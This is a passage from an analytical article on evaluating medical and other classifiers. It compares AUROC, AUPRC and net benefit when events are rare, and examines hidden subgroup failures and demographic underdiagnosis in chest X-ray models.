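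Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests Epic's model reduces deaths. It compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alert, and found that the odds of dying in hospital with sepsis had fallen by 44%. Dutta and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because the study identified sepsis from billing codes and staff may have started to record milder cases. For example, if 100 of 500 recorded patients die, the odds of death are 100 to 400. Recording another 300 patients with mild cases, all of whom survive, changes the odds to 100 to 700, a fall of 43% with the same number of deaths. Recorded cases would have to rise by about 60% to explain the whole effect, so some of the benefit could be real. Nobody has yet shown whether version 2 reduces deaths, and Wong and colleagues did not design their study to test this.

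## The proposal to replace AUROC with AUPRC when events are rare

In Ohio, Sepsis Watch had a very high AUROC but a low AUPRC. Courses and research papers often advise relying on AUPRC when events are rare, arguing that AUROC makes a model look better than it is. *Plan First, Judge Later, Run Better* (2026), a paper on detecting industrial faults, and *Graph Neural Networks in Multi-Omics Cancer Research* (2025), a survey, both call AUPRC "particularly informative" in such cases. This advice is a poor general rule, although it is based on a real limitation of AUROC.

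### The argument for AUPRC

Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, gave the standard argument for this proposal. When negatives greatly outnumber events, a large increase in false alarms barely changes the false positive rate, so it barely moves the ROC curve. Precision compares false alarms with correct alarms, so it falls sharply.

The table shows results for one classifier on 100,000 cases at three levels of prevalence. The classifier has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, as in a scenario from *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026). If the scores of events and of negatives are normally distributed with the same spread, these rates imply an AUROC of 0.93.

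| Prevalence | 50% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 50,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Events caught | 40,000 | 800 | 80 |
| False alarms | 5,000 | 9,900 | 9,990 |
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Precision | 88.9% | 7.5% | 0.8% |

At a prevalence of 0.1%, staff would have to investigate about 125 false alarms for each event they found. AUPRC does react to this change. In another scenario, Baygin and colleagues took 100 events and 100 negatives, then repeated each negative 99 times to bring the prevalence down to 1%. The AUROC stayed at 0.866, while average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354. (Average precision, the usual estimate of AUPRC, is the mean of the precision at the rank of each event.)

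Two models with the same AUROC can also perform differently on the same data. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated two models, both with an AUROC of 0.8, on 1,000 events and 10,000 negatives. One was good at "early retrieval", meaning that its highest scores went mostly to events. The score distributions they used imply that this model would catch the first 100 events with about one false alarm, while the other would raise about 260 to catch as many.

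AUROC and AUPRC may even rank two models in opposite orders. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 20 events and 2,000 negatives, in which model I has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514, while model II has 0.875 and 0.038. We get nearly the same figures if model I ranks ten events at the top and scatters the other ten evenly among the top 1,500 negatives, while model II scatters all 20 evenly among the top 500. Someone with time to check only ten cases would then find ten events with model I and at most one with model II.

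Saito and Rehmsmeier found a similar reversal when they retested five tools for finding microRNA genes, using worm data with 111 such genes among 13,555 candidates. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, at 0.886 against 0.772 for MiRFinder, but MiRFinder had about twice the AUPRC, at 0.106 against 0.054. MiRFinder could find a quarter of the genes with a precision of about 25%, which would suit a laboratory that has to confirm each candidate by experiment. Saito and Rehmsmeier described the other tools' precision as close to random, which seems too harsh on RNAmicro, since a random ranking would have an AUPRC of only 0.008.

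Such reversals happen only when the models' ROC curves cross. Davis and Goadrich proved that if one model's ROC curve is above another's everywhere, its precision-recall curve is too, however rare the events are.

### What each area averages

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reply that the rarity of events is the wrong reason to choose between the two metrics. They express both as averages over the events.

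Pick an event at random and call its score t. The false positive rate at that score, f(t), is the share of negatives that score higher than this event. It is therefore also the chance that a random negative outranks the event. AUROC is the chance that a random event outranks a random negative, so

AUROC = 1 − average of f(t)

AUPRC is the average, over the same events, of the precision at score t. Precision falls short of 1 by the share of flagged cases that are false alarms. If π is the prevalence and s(t) is the share of all cases that score above t, then false alarms make up (1 − π)f(t) of all cases and (1 − π)f(t)/s(t) of the flagged ones. This gives

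AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of f(t)/s(t)

The factor 1 − π is the same for every model on a given dataset, so the two metrics can rank models differently only because AUPRC divides by s(t). This division multiplies the false positive rate by 1,000 at a score that 0.1% of cases exceed, but by only two at a score that half of them exceed. AUPRC therefore penalises false alarms near the top of the ranking much more heavily than those further down, whereas AUROC treats them equally.

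The difference can be large. Suppose a model ranks 1,000 cases and the four events are at ranks 2, 10, 100 and 500. Its AUROC is 0.849 and its average precision is 0.185. The table shows the effect of moving one event up one place, past the negative just above it.

| Correction | Gain in AUROC | Gain in average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 2 to 1 | 0.00025 | 0.125 |
| Rank 10 to 9 | 0.00025 | 0.0056 |
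| Rank 100 to 99 | 0.00025 | 0.00008 |
| Rank 500 to 499 | 0.00025 | 0.000004 |

Moving the last event from rank 500 to rank 101 would raise AUROC by 0.10 but average precision by only 0.008, about a sixteenth of the gain in average precision from swapping the top two cases. Yet the move would let a screening programme that could examine 101 people catch all four events instead of three.

McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that correcting a higher-ranked mistake always raises AUPRC more than correcting a lower-ranked one. This is not always true, and their proof overlooks that a correction also changes s(t). Moving the m-th event from rank k + 1 to rank k raises average precision by m/(k(k + 1)) divided by the number of events. If a ranking starts with ten negatives, followed by ten events, one negative and another event, swapping ranks 21 and 22 raises average precision more than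 twice as much as swapping ranks 10 and 11. Long runs of events are unusual when events are rare, so the theorem remains a good rule of thumb.

### Groups with different prevalence

The extra weight AUPRC gives to the top of the ranking can put a group with few events at a disadvantage. If a model is calibrated for a group in which 0.1% of people have the event, it can give at most 0.2% of that group a risk above 50%, since otherwise the average prediction would exceed the prevalence. People from a group with more events will then fill most of the top ranks in the pooled data. McDermott and colleagues conclude that as prevalence in one group approaches zero, the correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly involve two people from the other group. A developer who selects models by AUPRC may therefore improve the ranking in the higher-prevalence group and neglect the lower-prevalence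 one.

They first simulated two groups of 200 people, with prevalences of 5% and 1%. In each of 50 steps they corrected one mistake, chosen at random to represent optimising AUROC or by highest score to represent optimising AUPRC. Under the AUPRC procedure the 5% group improved faster than the 1% group, while under the AUROC procedure both improved together. This illustrates the theorem but does not test it, because the procedure assumed that correcting the highest-scoring mistake would raise AUPRC most.

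A second simulation was more realistic. At each of 25 steps, McDermott and colleagues tried 15 random reshufflings of the ranking (their appendix says 20), moving each case by at most three places, and kept the one with the best AUROC or AUPRC. Selecting by AUPRC reduced the AUROC within the 1% group. But each group had only 100 people, so the 1% group had about one event, and its AUROC depended on where that person ranked. Repeating the simulation on 20 random datasets reduces this problem, but the groups are still unrealistically small.

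They also trained models on four public datasets, covering income, reoffending, law exam results and deaths in intensive care. They compared groups by sex and by race in each dataset, which gave eight comparisons. For each one, they checked whether high validation AUPRC went with a larger test-set advantage for the higher-prevalence group than high validation AUROC did. Results were mixed where the two groups had similar prevalence, but the expected bias appeared where prevalence differed more. Across the eight comparisons, the rank correlation between the prevalence ratio and the strength of the bias was 0.905.

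This supports the direction of the effect, but none of the datasets had rare events. Prevalence ranged from 9% to 97%, and the largest ratio between two groups was 2.8. The study did not test on real data whether selecting by AUPRC does much harm at a prevalence of 1% or below.

### Where the advice came from

McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers using keywords, language models and manual reading, and found 424 that recommended AUPRC over AUROC for data with few events. Of these, 167 gave no source, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. The most common citation was to Davis and Goadrich, who recommended looking at precision-recall curves but never said that the area under them was a better score. Saito and Rehmsmeier also mainly recommended the plot, although they used the area under the curve to support their comparisons.

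The ROC and precision-recall curves contain the same information, because the number of negatives in a test set is fixed. If 100 of 9,900 negatives are false alarms, the other 9,800 must be true negatives. A popular justification for AUPRC, that it ignores the true negatives because they are numerous and easy to get right, is therefore weak.

Van Calster and colleagues argue that AUROC is not misleading. In their view, it measures how well a model separates events from non-events and was not meant to account for how harmful different errors are. They criticise AUPRC for mixing separation with the harm from errors without specifying how harmful each kind of error is.

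### Comparing two models on the same data

McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when nobody yet knows how people will use a model, because there is no reason to value correcting one mistake over another. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, as when chemists choose a few molecules for costly experiments.

The second recommendation is sound, but giving every one-rank improvement equal weight is not neutral when events are rare. Moving an event from rank 500 to rank 499 counts as much towards AUROC as moving it from rank 21 to rank 20, even if a clinic can see only 20 patients. In Davis and Goadrich's example, model I finds more events if the user checks fewer than about 310 of the 2,020 cases, and model II finds more above that number. A user who knows roughly how many cases they can check can choose between the models without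 AUROC or AUPRC.

McDermott and colleagues also recommend AUROC when misses are very costly, as in cancer screening, because the important mistakes are then lower in the ranking. But AUROC gives those mistakes no extra weight. Saito and Rehmsmeier's two simulated models have the same AUROC, yet the one with poor early retrieval is better once recall has to exceed about 72%. At 90% recall, it would raise about 4,400 false alarms, compared with 6,600 for the other, so a screening programme should prefer it but could not identify it by AUROC.

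AUPRC is also easier to miscalculate. Davis and Goadrich describe a model with one known point on its precision-recall curve, at 2% recall and 100% precision, on data with 433 events and 56,164 negatives. Joining this point to the end of the curve with a straight line gives an area of 0.50. The correct area is 0.031, because precision drops steeply as soon as the threshold is lowered.

### Comparing hospitals or subgroups

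AUPRC is a poor choice for comparing places or groups with different prevalence. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, found that the AUPRC of random predictions rose roughly in line with the share of anomalies. On an image test where 90% of cases are anomalies, random predictions score about 0.90. *SubROC* (2025), which describes a method for finding subgroups where a model does badly, found that differences in prevalence between subgroups skewed the search when it used AUPRC.

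Hermary and colleagues see it as an advantage of AUPRC that random AUPRCs varied less than random AUROCs. At the most extreme ratios, random AUROCs strayed from 0.5 by about 0.25. One would expect a deviation that large from a test set with a single event. With 100 events and 9,900 negatives, the standard deviation of a random AUROC is only 0.03, so the instability comes from the small number of events, not from their low share.

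Precision at a chosen threshold has the same weakness, as the formula given earlier implies. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) describes a detector whose precision averaged 95.5% on two pools in which events made up 100% and 82% of cases, but was 18.3% on a third pool in which they made up 10.5%.

Researchers have tried to adjust AUPRC for prevalence. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) divides average precision by prevalence to show how much better a model does than a random ranking. But this overcorrects. For the model that Baygin and colleagues tested at two prevalences, the ratio would be 1.8 at 50%, where its maximum is 2, and 35 at 1%, although the model ranked events against negatives equally well in both.

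*meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for comparing subgroups, offers the area under the precision-recall-gain curve instead. It rescales precision as

precision gain = (precision − π) / ((1 − π) × precision)

and rescales recall in the same way. Substituting the formula for precision shows that precision gain equals 1 − f/r, where f is the false positive rate and r is recall, so prevalence cancels out. It does not cancel out of recall gain. At a prevalence of 1%, the thresholds that catch between 1% and 10% of events take up 91% of the recall-gain axis, so the area says little about a model's ability to find most of the events.

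AUROC is better than AUPRC for these comparisons, provided the groups contain similar kinds of patients. Each hospital also needs to know the precision and the number of alerts at its own threshold, because neither AUROC nor AUPRC measures performance at a single threshold.

### Partial areas and fixed recall

A partial AUROC covers only part of the ROC curve, such as false positive rates below 1%. This removes thresholds that nobody would use, but the number of false alarms per event at that limit still depends on prevalence. A false positive rate of 1% produces about one false alarm per event when prevalence is 1%, and about 100 when it is 0.01%. Van Calster and colleagues object to minimum levels of recall for a similar reason, since the same minimum can imply very different thresholds for acting.

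In *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification*, Guéneau, Celisse and Delange (2026) reject both AUROC and AUPRC for work such as fraud detection, where investigators need to limit the share of alarms that are false. Their alternative takes the highest recall a model can achieve at each possible limit and averages it over all limits. But as they define the two measures, this average equals AUPRC, because both are the area of the same region, computed by integrating over recall for AUPRC and over the limit for their measure.

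Their partial version, which averages only over the limits that investigators would accept, does differ from AUPRC, but it is fragile when events are few. If the highest-scoring case is a negative, the model has to catch nine events before false alarms can fall to 10% of all alarms.

Precision at a fixed recall is simpler to report and easy to understand. Wong and colleagues reported it for sepsis at 60% recall. But the result depends on the recall chosen, as Saito and Rehmsmeier's two models show, and it is imprecise when there are few events. With 20 events, the score of the twelfth-highest-scoring event alone determines the threshold for 60% recall.

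### Putting a price on errors

If users can say how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss, they can choose a threshold directly. Suppose a miss is as bad as nine false alarms, and a model gives a case probability p of being an event. Flagging the case is worthwhile if 9p is greater than 1 − p, which is true when p is above 10%.

Baygin and colleagues tested other ways of choosing the threshold. They set thresholds on 2,000 validation cases and measured the total loss on 2,000 test cases, with a prevalence of 10% and each miss counted as much as 20 false alarms.

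| Rule for choosing the threshold | Recall | Precision | Cost per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 | 78% | 70% | 473.5 |
| Default of 0.5 | 82% | 60% | 414.0 |
| Highest Peirce's measure | 89% | 50% | 308.0 |
| Lowest cost | 92% | 44% | 279.5 |
| Recall of at least 95% | 95% | 35% | 274.0 |

The threshold with the highest F1 had the highest cost. The rule that minimised cost on the validation set had the second-lowest cost on the test set, close to the lowest.

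Net benefit, which Van Calster and colleagues recommend for medical models, expresses the same trade-off in units of events caught. With n cases and a threshold probability of t,

net benefit = events caught / n − (false alarms / n) × t / (1 − t)

At a threshold of 10%, net benefit counts each caught event as one and subtracts a ninth for each false alarm. Analysts compare a model's net benefit with that of flagging nobody and flagging everybody. In the external validation of ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, 434 of the 894 women had a malignant tumour. The model flagged 414 of them and 164 women with benign tumours, so its net benefit per woman was 0.443. Giving every woman advanced surgery would have had a net benefit of 0.428. The difference is equivalent to 13 fewer unnecessary operations per 100 women, with no additional malignant tumours missed.

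Net benefit also shows how much a model's value depends on prevalence. With the ratio kept at nine to one, the classifier with an AUROC of 0.93 is better than flagging everybody or flagging nobody at a prevalence of 10%. At 50%, flagging everybody would be better. At 1%, flagging nobody would be better, because the false alarms outweigh the events caught. A stricter threshold might make the model useful at 1%, but we can't determine that threshold from its AUROC or AUPRC.

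Calibration errors can distort these calculations. ADNEX underestimated the risk in the validation data, so the threshold with the lowest expected cost at a cost ratio of nine to one was 6% instead of 10%. Net benefit cannot exceed the prevalence, so for very rare events the values are tiny and a few misses can change which model looks best.

Agreeing on the ratio is harder. When asked about ADNEX, clinicians from different countries gave thresholds ranging from 5%, which means accepting 19 unnecessary operations per malignant tumour treated, to 40%, which means accepting 1.5. A decision curve, which plots net benefit over the whole range of thresholds, shows whether this disagreement matters. It did not matter for ADNEX, because the model had a higher net benefit than both simple policies at every threshold in the range.

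## Chest X-ray models and subgroups nobody labelled

Net benefit, like AUROC and AUPRC, gives one number for a whole test set, so it can hide a failure in a small group. An evaluator can score each group separately only if somebody has recorded who belongs to it. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) studies cases where nobody has recorded this. Its term "hidden stratification" means that a class such as "collapsed lung" contains unrecognised subgroups, and that a model may do much worse on some of them.

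Their main example is a neural network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network's AUROC for detecting collapsed lungs was 0.87. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Oakden-Rayner then labelled the collapsed-lung X-rays in the test set by whether a drain was visible.

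| | AUROC | Recall at a false positive rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All collapsed lungs | 0.87 | 94% |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 99% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 85% |

In the test set, 80% of collapsed lungs had a drain, which meant the patient had already been diagnosed and treated. An untreated collapsed lung can kill, but the overall AUROC mostly measured performance on patients who no longer needed the model. Precision was 90% with a drain and 60% without, though part of that gap probably reflects how common collapsed lungs are among patients with drains.

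The published figures are not quite consistent. If all three AUROCs used the same negatives, the overall AUROC would be the average of the other two, weighted by their shares of the events. If 80% of the events had drains, it would be 0.91, but the published 0.87 implies about 60%. Some of the figures may come from different sets of images. The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 is large either way.

### When models fail on a subgroup

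Oakden-Rayner and colleagues name four conditions that make a model more likely to fail on a subgroup. The subgroup may be rare, its signs may be hard to see, its labels may often be wrong, or it may lack a misleading cue that the rest of the class has. Collapsed lungs without drains are an example of the last condition.

To test the effects of rarity and poor labels, they used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 20 classes, each made up of five types. They trained a network using only the 20 class labels. In some classes, accuracy on the worst type was over 30 percentage points below accuracy on the whole class. When they removed 75% of the dolphin photographs from the training set, accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, but accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%. When they mislabelled a quarter of the mountain photographs, accuracy on mountains fell from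 90% to 73%, while accuracy on the class that includes mountains fell by five points.

A hip fracture model with an AUROC of 0.994 had a recall of 98% on all fractures but 90% on subtle ones. It missed four of the 38 subtle fractures, and with so few cases the 95% confidence interval for that 90% is wide, at about 76% to 96%.

On bone X-rays that radiologists had marked as normal or abnormal, the model did worst on degenerative joint disease, the largest subgroup. Joint disease made up 43% of the abnormal images, and the model's AUROC on it was 0.76, compared with 0.91 overall. Its AUROC was 0.98 on metal implants, which made up 11%. Metal is easy to see, whereas joint disease is subtle, and radiologists had marked only 60% of its cases as abnormal. Rarity therefore isn't a reliable guide to where a model will fail. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that this failure matters to patients,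 since joint disease is rarely urgent.

An overall score usually reflects performance on the largest subgroup most. If 90% of events belong to a subtype with 95% recall and the rest to one with 10% recall, overall recall is 86.5%. *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts* (Maxson, Corizzo and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and tests how general the pattern is on 48 public datasets. It merges the several classes in each dataset into one common class and one rare class, so the rare class's subtypes are known. Across the datasets, overall balanced accuracy had a correlation of 0.985 with balanced accuracy on the largest subtype and 0.789 with balanced accuracy on the smallest. In a second collection the correlations were 0.946 and 0.194, but its eight datasets are too few for a reliable estimate. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, because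 the largest subtype supplies the most events.

Maxson and colleagues propose weighting test cases from small subtypes more heavily, using a second model to estimate each case's subtype. In the 48 datasets, this reduced the difference between the two correlations from 0.196 to 0.129. Using the true subtypes instead of estimated ones reduced it to 0.047. In some datasets the weighting raised the overall score because the small subtypes were easier. The method needs subtype labels in the training data, so it would not have exposed the problem with chest drains.

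### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Differences between hospitals can also give a model a misleading cue. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from the NIH and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Pneumonia appeared in 1.2% of the NIH images and 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, partly because a Mount Sinai image counted as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The external test set, from Indiana, had a prevalence of 1.0%.

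| Trained on | Both hospitals pooled | Mount Sinai only | NIH only | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |
| Nothing but the hospital's name | 0.861 | 0.5 | 0.5 | n/a |

The last row shows a rule that gives every Mount Sinai patient a higher score than every NIH patient and ignores the X-ray. The reported precision figures imply that about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test set came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the negatives from the NIH. About 74% of case-negative pairs therefore match a Mount Sinai case with an NIH negative, and the rule ranks all of these correctly. Another 25% match two patients from the same hospital, where the rule is right half the time. This gives an AUROC of 0.74 + 0.25/2, or about 0.86.

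Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for over 99.9% of the images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most parts of an image were enough on their own. A network could also distinguish Mount Sinai's wards from its emergency department every time. The wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%), so a model for a single hospital could also use such cues to predict pneumonia.

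The model ranked patients in Indiana about as well as patients within each hospital system it was trained on. Its AUROC was 0.815 in Indiana, 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. The fall from 0.931 on the pooled test set to 0.815 in Indiana therefore doesn't show that the model failed to transfer, because the pooled figure mostly reflected comparisons between patients from different hospitals. The Indiana estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.745 to 0.885, because the Indiana test set had only 39 cases of pneumonia.

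Relying on the hospital may also make a model worse at detecting disease. Zech and colleagues drew samples of 10,000 patients from each hospital and kept the overall prevalence at 5%. When both hospitals had a prevalence of 5%, the AUROC was 0.739 on the pooled data and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on the pooled data and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana data had 39 cases and the confidence intervals for its two figures overlap, so the evidence that detection got worse is weaker than the evidence that the pooled score was inflated.

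External validation exposed this cue because identifying the hospital doesn't help a model when all the patients come from the same one. External validation may not expose a cue that is present at every hospital. Doctors in most hospitals treat collapsed lungs with drains, so a model that relies on drains could score well at every site. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* gives the same warning about models said to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays.

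### Underdiagnosis by sex, age, race and insurance

Some groups are recorded, but evaluators often don't check them. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained networks on three public datasets totalling 707,626 X-rays. One of the labels was "no finding", meaning the radiologist's report mentioned none of the listed diseases. They defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients with a disease whom the model labels "no finding". A triage system would put these patients at the back of the queue.

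In the MIMIC-CXR data from a Boston hospital, underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Patients in two of these groups often had even higher rates; Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women. The groups with more underdiagnosis also had fewer false alarms, so the model wasn't making more errors of both kinds for them.

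Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in Stanford's CheXpert dataset. In the NIH data, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates instead. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest several reasons, including a test set with only 37 usable images of patients over 80 and a hospital that admits only people with illnesses its researchers are studying.

A gap in underdiagnosis doesn't have to mean that a model is worse at recognising disease in one group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used one threshold for everybody, and models tend to give healthier scores to a group with little disease, including its sick members. *meval*, the statistical toolbox for comparing subgroups, reproduced a racial gap in "no finding" errors on MIMIC-CXR but found no significant difference in AUROC. The ROC curves for Black and white patients were similar, but the shared threshold fell at a different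 point on each. But the test set had only about 35 healthy patients in each racial group. With so few, by a standard formula, two AUROCs near 0.8 would have to differ by about 0.13 to be significant at the 5% level.

Which group is worse off also depends on the measure. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 young patients, of whom 100 are sick, and 1,000 old patients, of whom 500 are sick. The model labels 30 sick and 810 healthy young patients "no finding", along with 75 sick and 350 healthy old patients. A sick young patient is twice as likely to be missed as a sick old one (30% against 15%), but only 3.6% of the young patients labelled "no finding" are sick, compared with 17.6% of the old ones. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this kind of reversal for both age and sex. They argue that underdiagnosis rates should still be equal, because a low rate of disease in a group doesn't help its members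 who are sick.

Separate thresholds could equalise the rates, but a hospital would have to know each patient's group, choose a threshold for every combination of groups and accept more false alarms in some of them. Software also extracts the labels from radiologists' reports, so a patient whose disease the radiologist missed counts as healthy, and the measured rate leaves out patients whose disease both the radiologist and the model missed.

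These gaps persist in newer models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a model trained on images and text. On MIMIC-CXR, the model's underdiagnosis rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

### Whether a correction at one hospital holds at another

Developers can often close such a gap on data from the hospital where they trained the model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, covering four diagnostic tasks and four ways of grouping patients by age, sex and race. They compared ordinary training with methods that give more weight to small groups or remove demographic information from the network's internal features. With ordinary training, the share of enlarged hearts missed differed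 by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some of the corrected models closed this gap while keeping about the same AUROC.

Yang and colleagues then tested the models on five datasets from other places. Models with a high AUROC in Boston also had a high AUROC elsewhere in all 16 combinations of task and grouping, but gaps between groups were much less predictable. In five of the 16 combinations, the models with smaller gaps in Boston had larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the correlation was positive but weak. For example, a model trained at Stanford underdiagnosed men and women there at nearly the same rate, but on the Boston data its underdiagnosis rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men.

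Correcting one gap can also widen another. Among the "no finding" models, those with more equal underdiagnosis rates had less equal calibration between groups. A doctor who relies on the predicted probabilities might prefer the uncorrected model.

It is unclear how a developer with data from only one hospital should choose a model. Yang and colleagues got smaller gaps between groups elsewhere, on average, when they chose the model whose internal features revealed least about patients' demographics instead of the one with the smallest gap in Boston. But Gupta, Stanley and De Sousa Ribeiro found no such link when they adapted Rad-DINO, a large pretrained network (*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, 2026). Its early layers contained the least information about race, yet models built on those layers had the largest gaps.

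Some corrections seem to work on data from a new source. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) replaced the last layer of a network with a set of decision trees and retrained it on examples chosen as informative. This reduced gaps by sex, age and race, both on data like the training data and on data from a different source. However, the two datasets used, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, both come from large US teaching hospitals, so the test was narrow, and the results of Yang and colleagues give little reason to expect success everywhere. A hospital that adopts a corrected model therefore has to measure the gaps again on its own patients.

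### Searching for unlabelled subgroups

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways of finding hidden subgroups. In the first, experts list the subtypes that matter and label them in the test set. This gives the clearest results, but it is slow and finds only subtypes the experts thought of. In the second, experts look for patterns in a model's errors, which is how the radiologist noticed the drains. This takes less work, but a rare subgroup may produce too few errors to show a pattern.

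The third is to let an algorithm sort the images into groups and check whether the model does badly in any of them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried k-means, a simple clustering method, on the network's internal features. Among the images of collapsed lungs, it produced a group with many errors, in which 17% of the images showed a drain, and a group with few errors, in which 84% did. It failed on the bone X-rays because the proportions of images with joint disease and metalwork hardly differed between the two groups.

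*Domino* (2022) introduced a more elaborate version. A separate model, trained on images and their captions, converts each image into a list of numbers describing its content. Domino then groups images that have similar content and on which the tested model makes similar predictions and errors. It also suggests a phrase to describe each group. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) treats such a description as a hypothesis that someone still has to check against other images.

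In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) applied a simplified version of Domino to a model that detects enlarged hearts, using 223,228 X-rays from an extended version of CheXpert. They compared the 15 groups Domino found with 17 groups from the patients' records.

| | Recorded groups | Discovered groups |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 39% to 60% | 10% to 98% |
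| Accuracy | 80% to 95% | 61% to 92% |
| AUROC | 0.82 to 0.91 | 0.67 to 0.89 |

They conclude that the discovered groups reveal failures that ordinary subgroup analysis misses. The comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the algorithm used the model's own predictions to form the groups. If we split the images into those the model flags and those it doesn't, recall is 100% in the first group and zero in the second, whatever the patients have in common. The group with the lowest accuracy was close to being a group of only flagged images. The model flagged nearly every image in it, and 61% of those patients had an enlarged heart, so accuracy was 61%. A perfectly calibrated model that gave each of them a 61% chance would have had the same accuracy. The lowest-accuracy group was also the only one whose AUROC differed significantly from that of the other patients.

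Other groups are more informative. In one made up largely of men with a high body mass index, the model caught only about 10% of enlarged hearts, and Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending such patients to a specialist. They also retrained the model to do better on a group that contained many patients with pacemakers. The model's balanced accuracy on a separately labelled set of 200 images then rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. With a set that small, each figure has a margin of error of six points or more, so the gain could be chance.

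The groups also depend on the model used to describe the images. When Bissoto and colleagues switched from a general model to one trained on medical images, four of the 15 groups were associated with lung diseases, compared with none before. Both versions found a group with pacemakers. Several groups had no explanation in the records. For example, two groups with many tubes and other devices differed in recall by 24 points.

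Earlier researchers had found that models detect collapsed lungs better in one sex than the other. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) used groups found by clustering to trace this gap to chest drains, which were not equally common in men and women. An analysis by sex alone would not have revealed this cause. The difference between the sexes was highly significant with the natural mix of drains, but no longer significant when drains were balanced between them.

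Nobody knows how many hidden subgroups these methods miss, or how many of the groups they find are spurious. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) defines a false discovery rate for these methods, but calculating it requires a complete list of the model's true weak spots. Researchers therefore plant weak spots. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) added two artificial marks to X-rays, each linked to the disease. Comparing images with and without the first mark missed the much larger performance gaps caused by the second, while clustering found them without any labels. Planted marks are probably easier to find than real subgroups, because researchers design them to have a strong effect on the model.

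According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), clustering on a network's features may also miss failures caused by how the X-ray was taken, because training teaches networks to ignore such variation. This is plausible for some subtle differences, but Zech's networks could identify an image's hospital almost perfectly, and the groups Bissoto and colleagues found were linked more strongly to how the image was taken than to anything about the patient.

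### Small groups and many comparisons

A clustering algorithm returns groups even if all the patients are alike, as Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*. If an analyst finds the groups and measures the gaps in performance between them on the same data, those gaps will look too large, just as the best of many models looks better than it is. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues chose pairs of clusters by how much their errors differed on the test set, so those differences are probably exaggerated. Bissoto and colleagues avoided this problem by forming their groups on the validation set and measuring performance on the test set.

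Recorded groups raise a similar difficulty once analysts combine them. Two sexes, four age bands and five racial groups produce 89 possible groups, from "women" to "Black women over 80". Comparing every pair would take 3,916 tests. *meval* instead runs 89 tests, comparing each group with its opposite, such as young women with older men. If the model worked equally well for everyone, four or five of these tests would still appear significant at the 5% level by chance. *meval* therefore applies a correction that requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/89, or about 0.0006, to count as significant.

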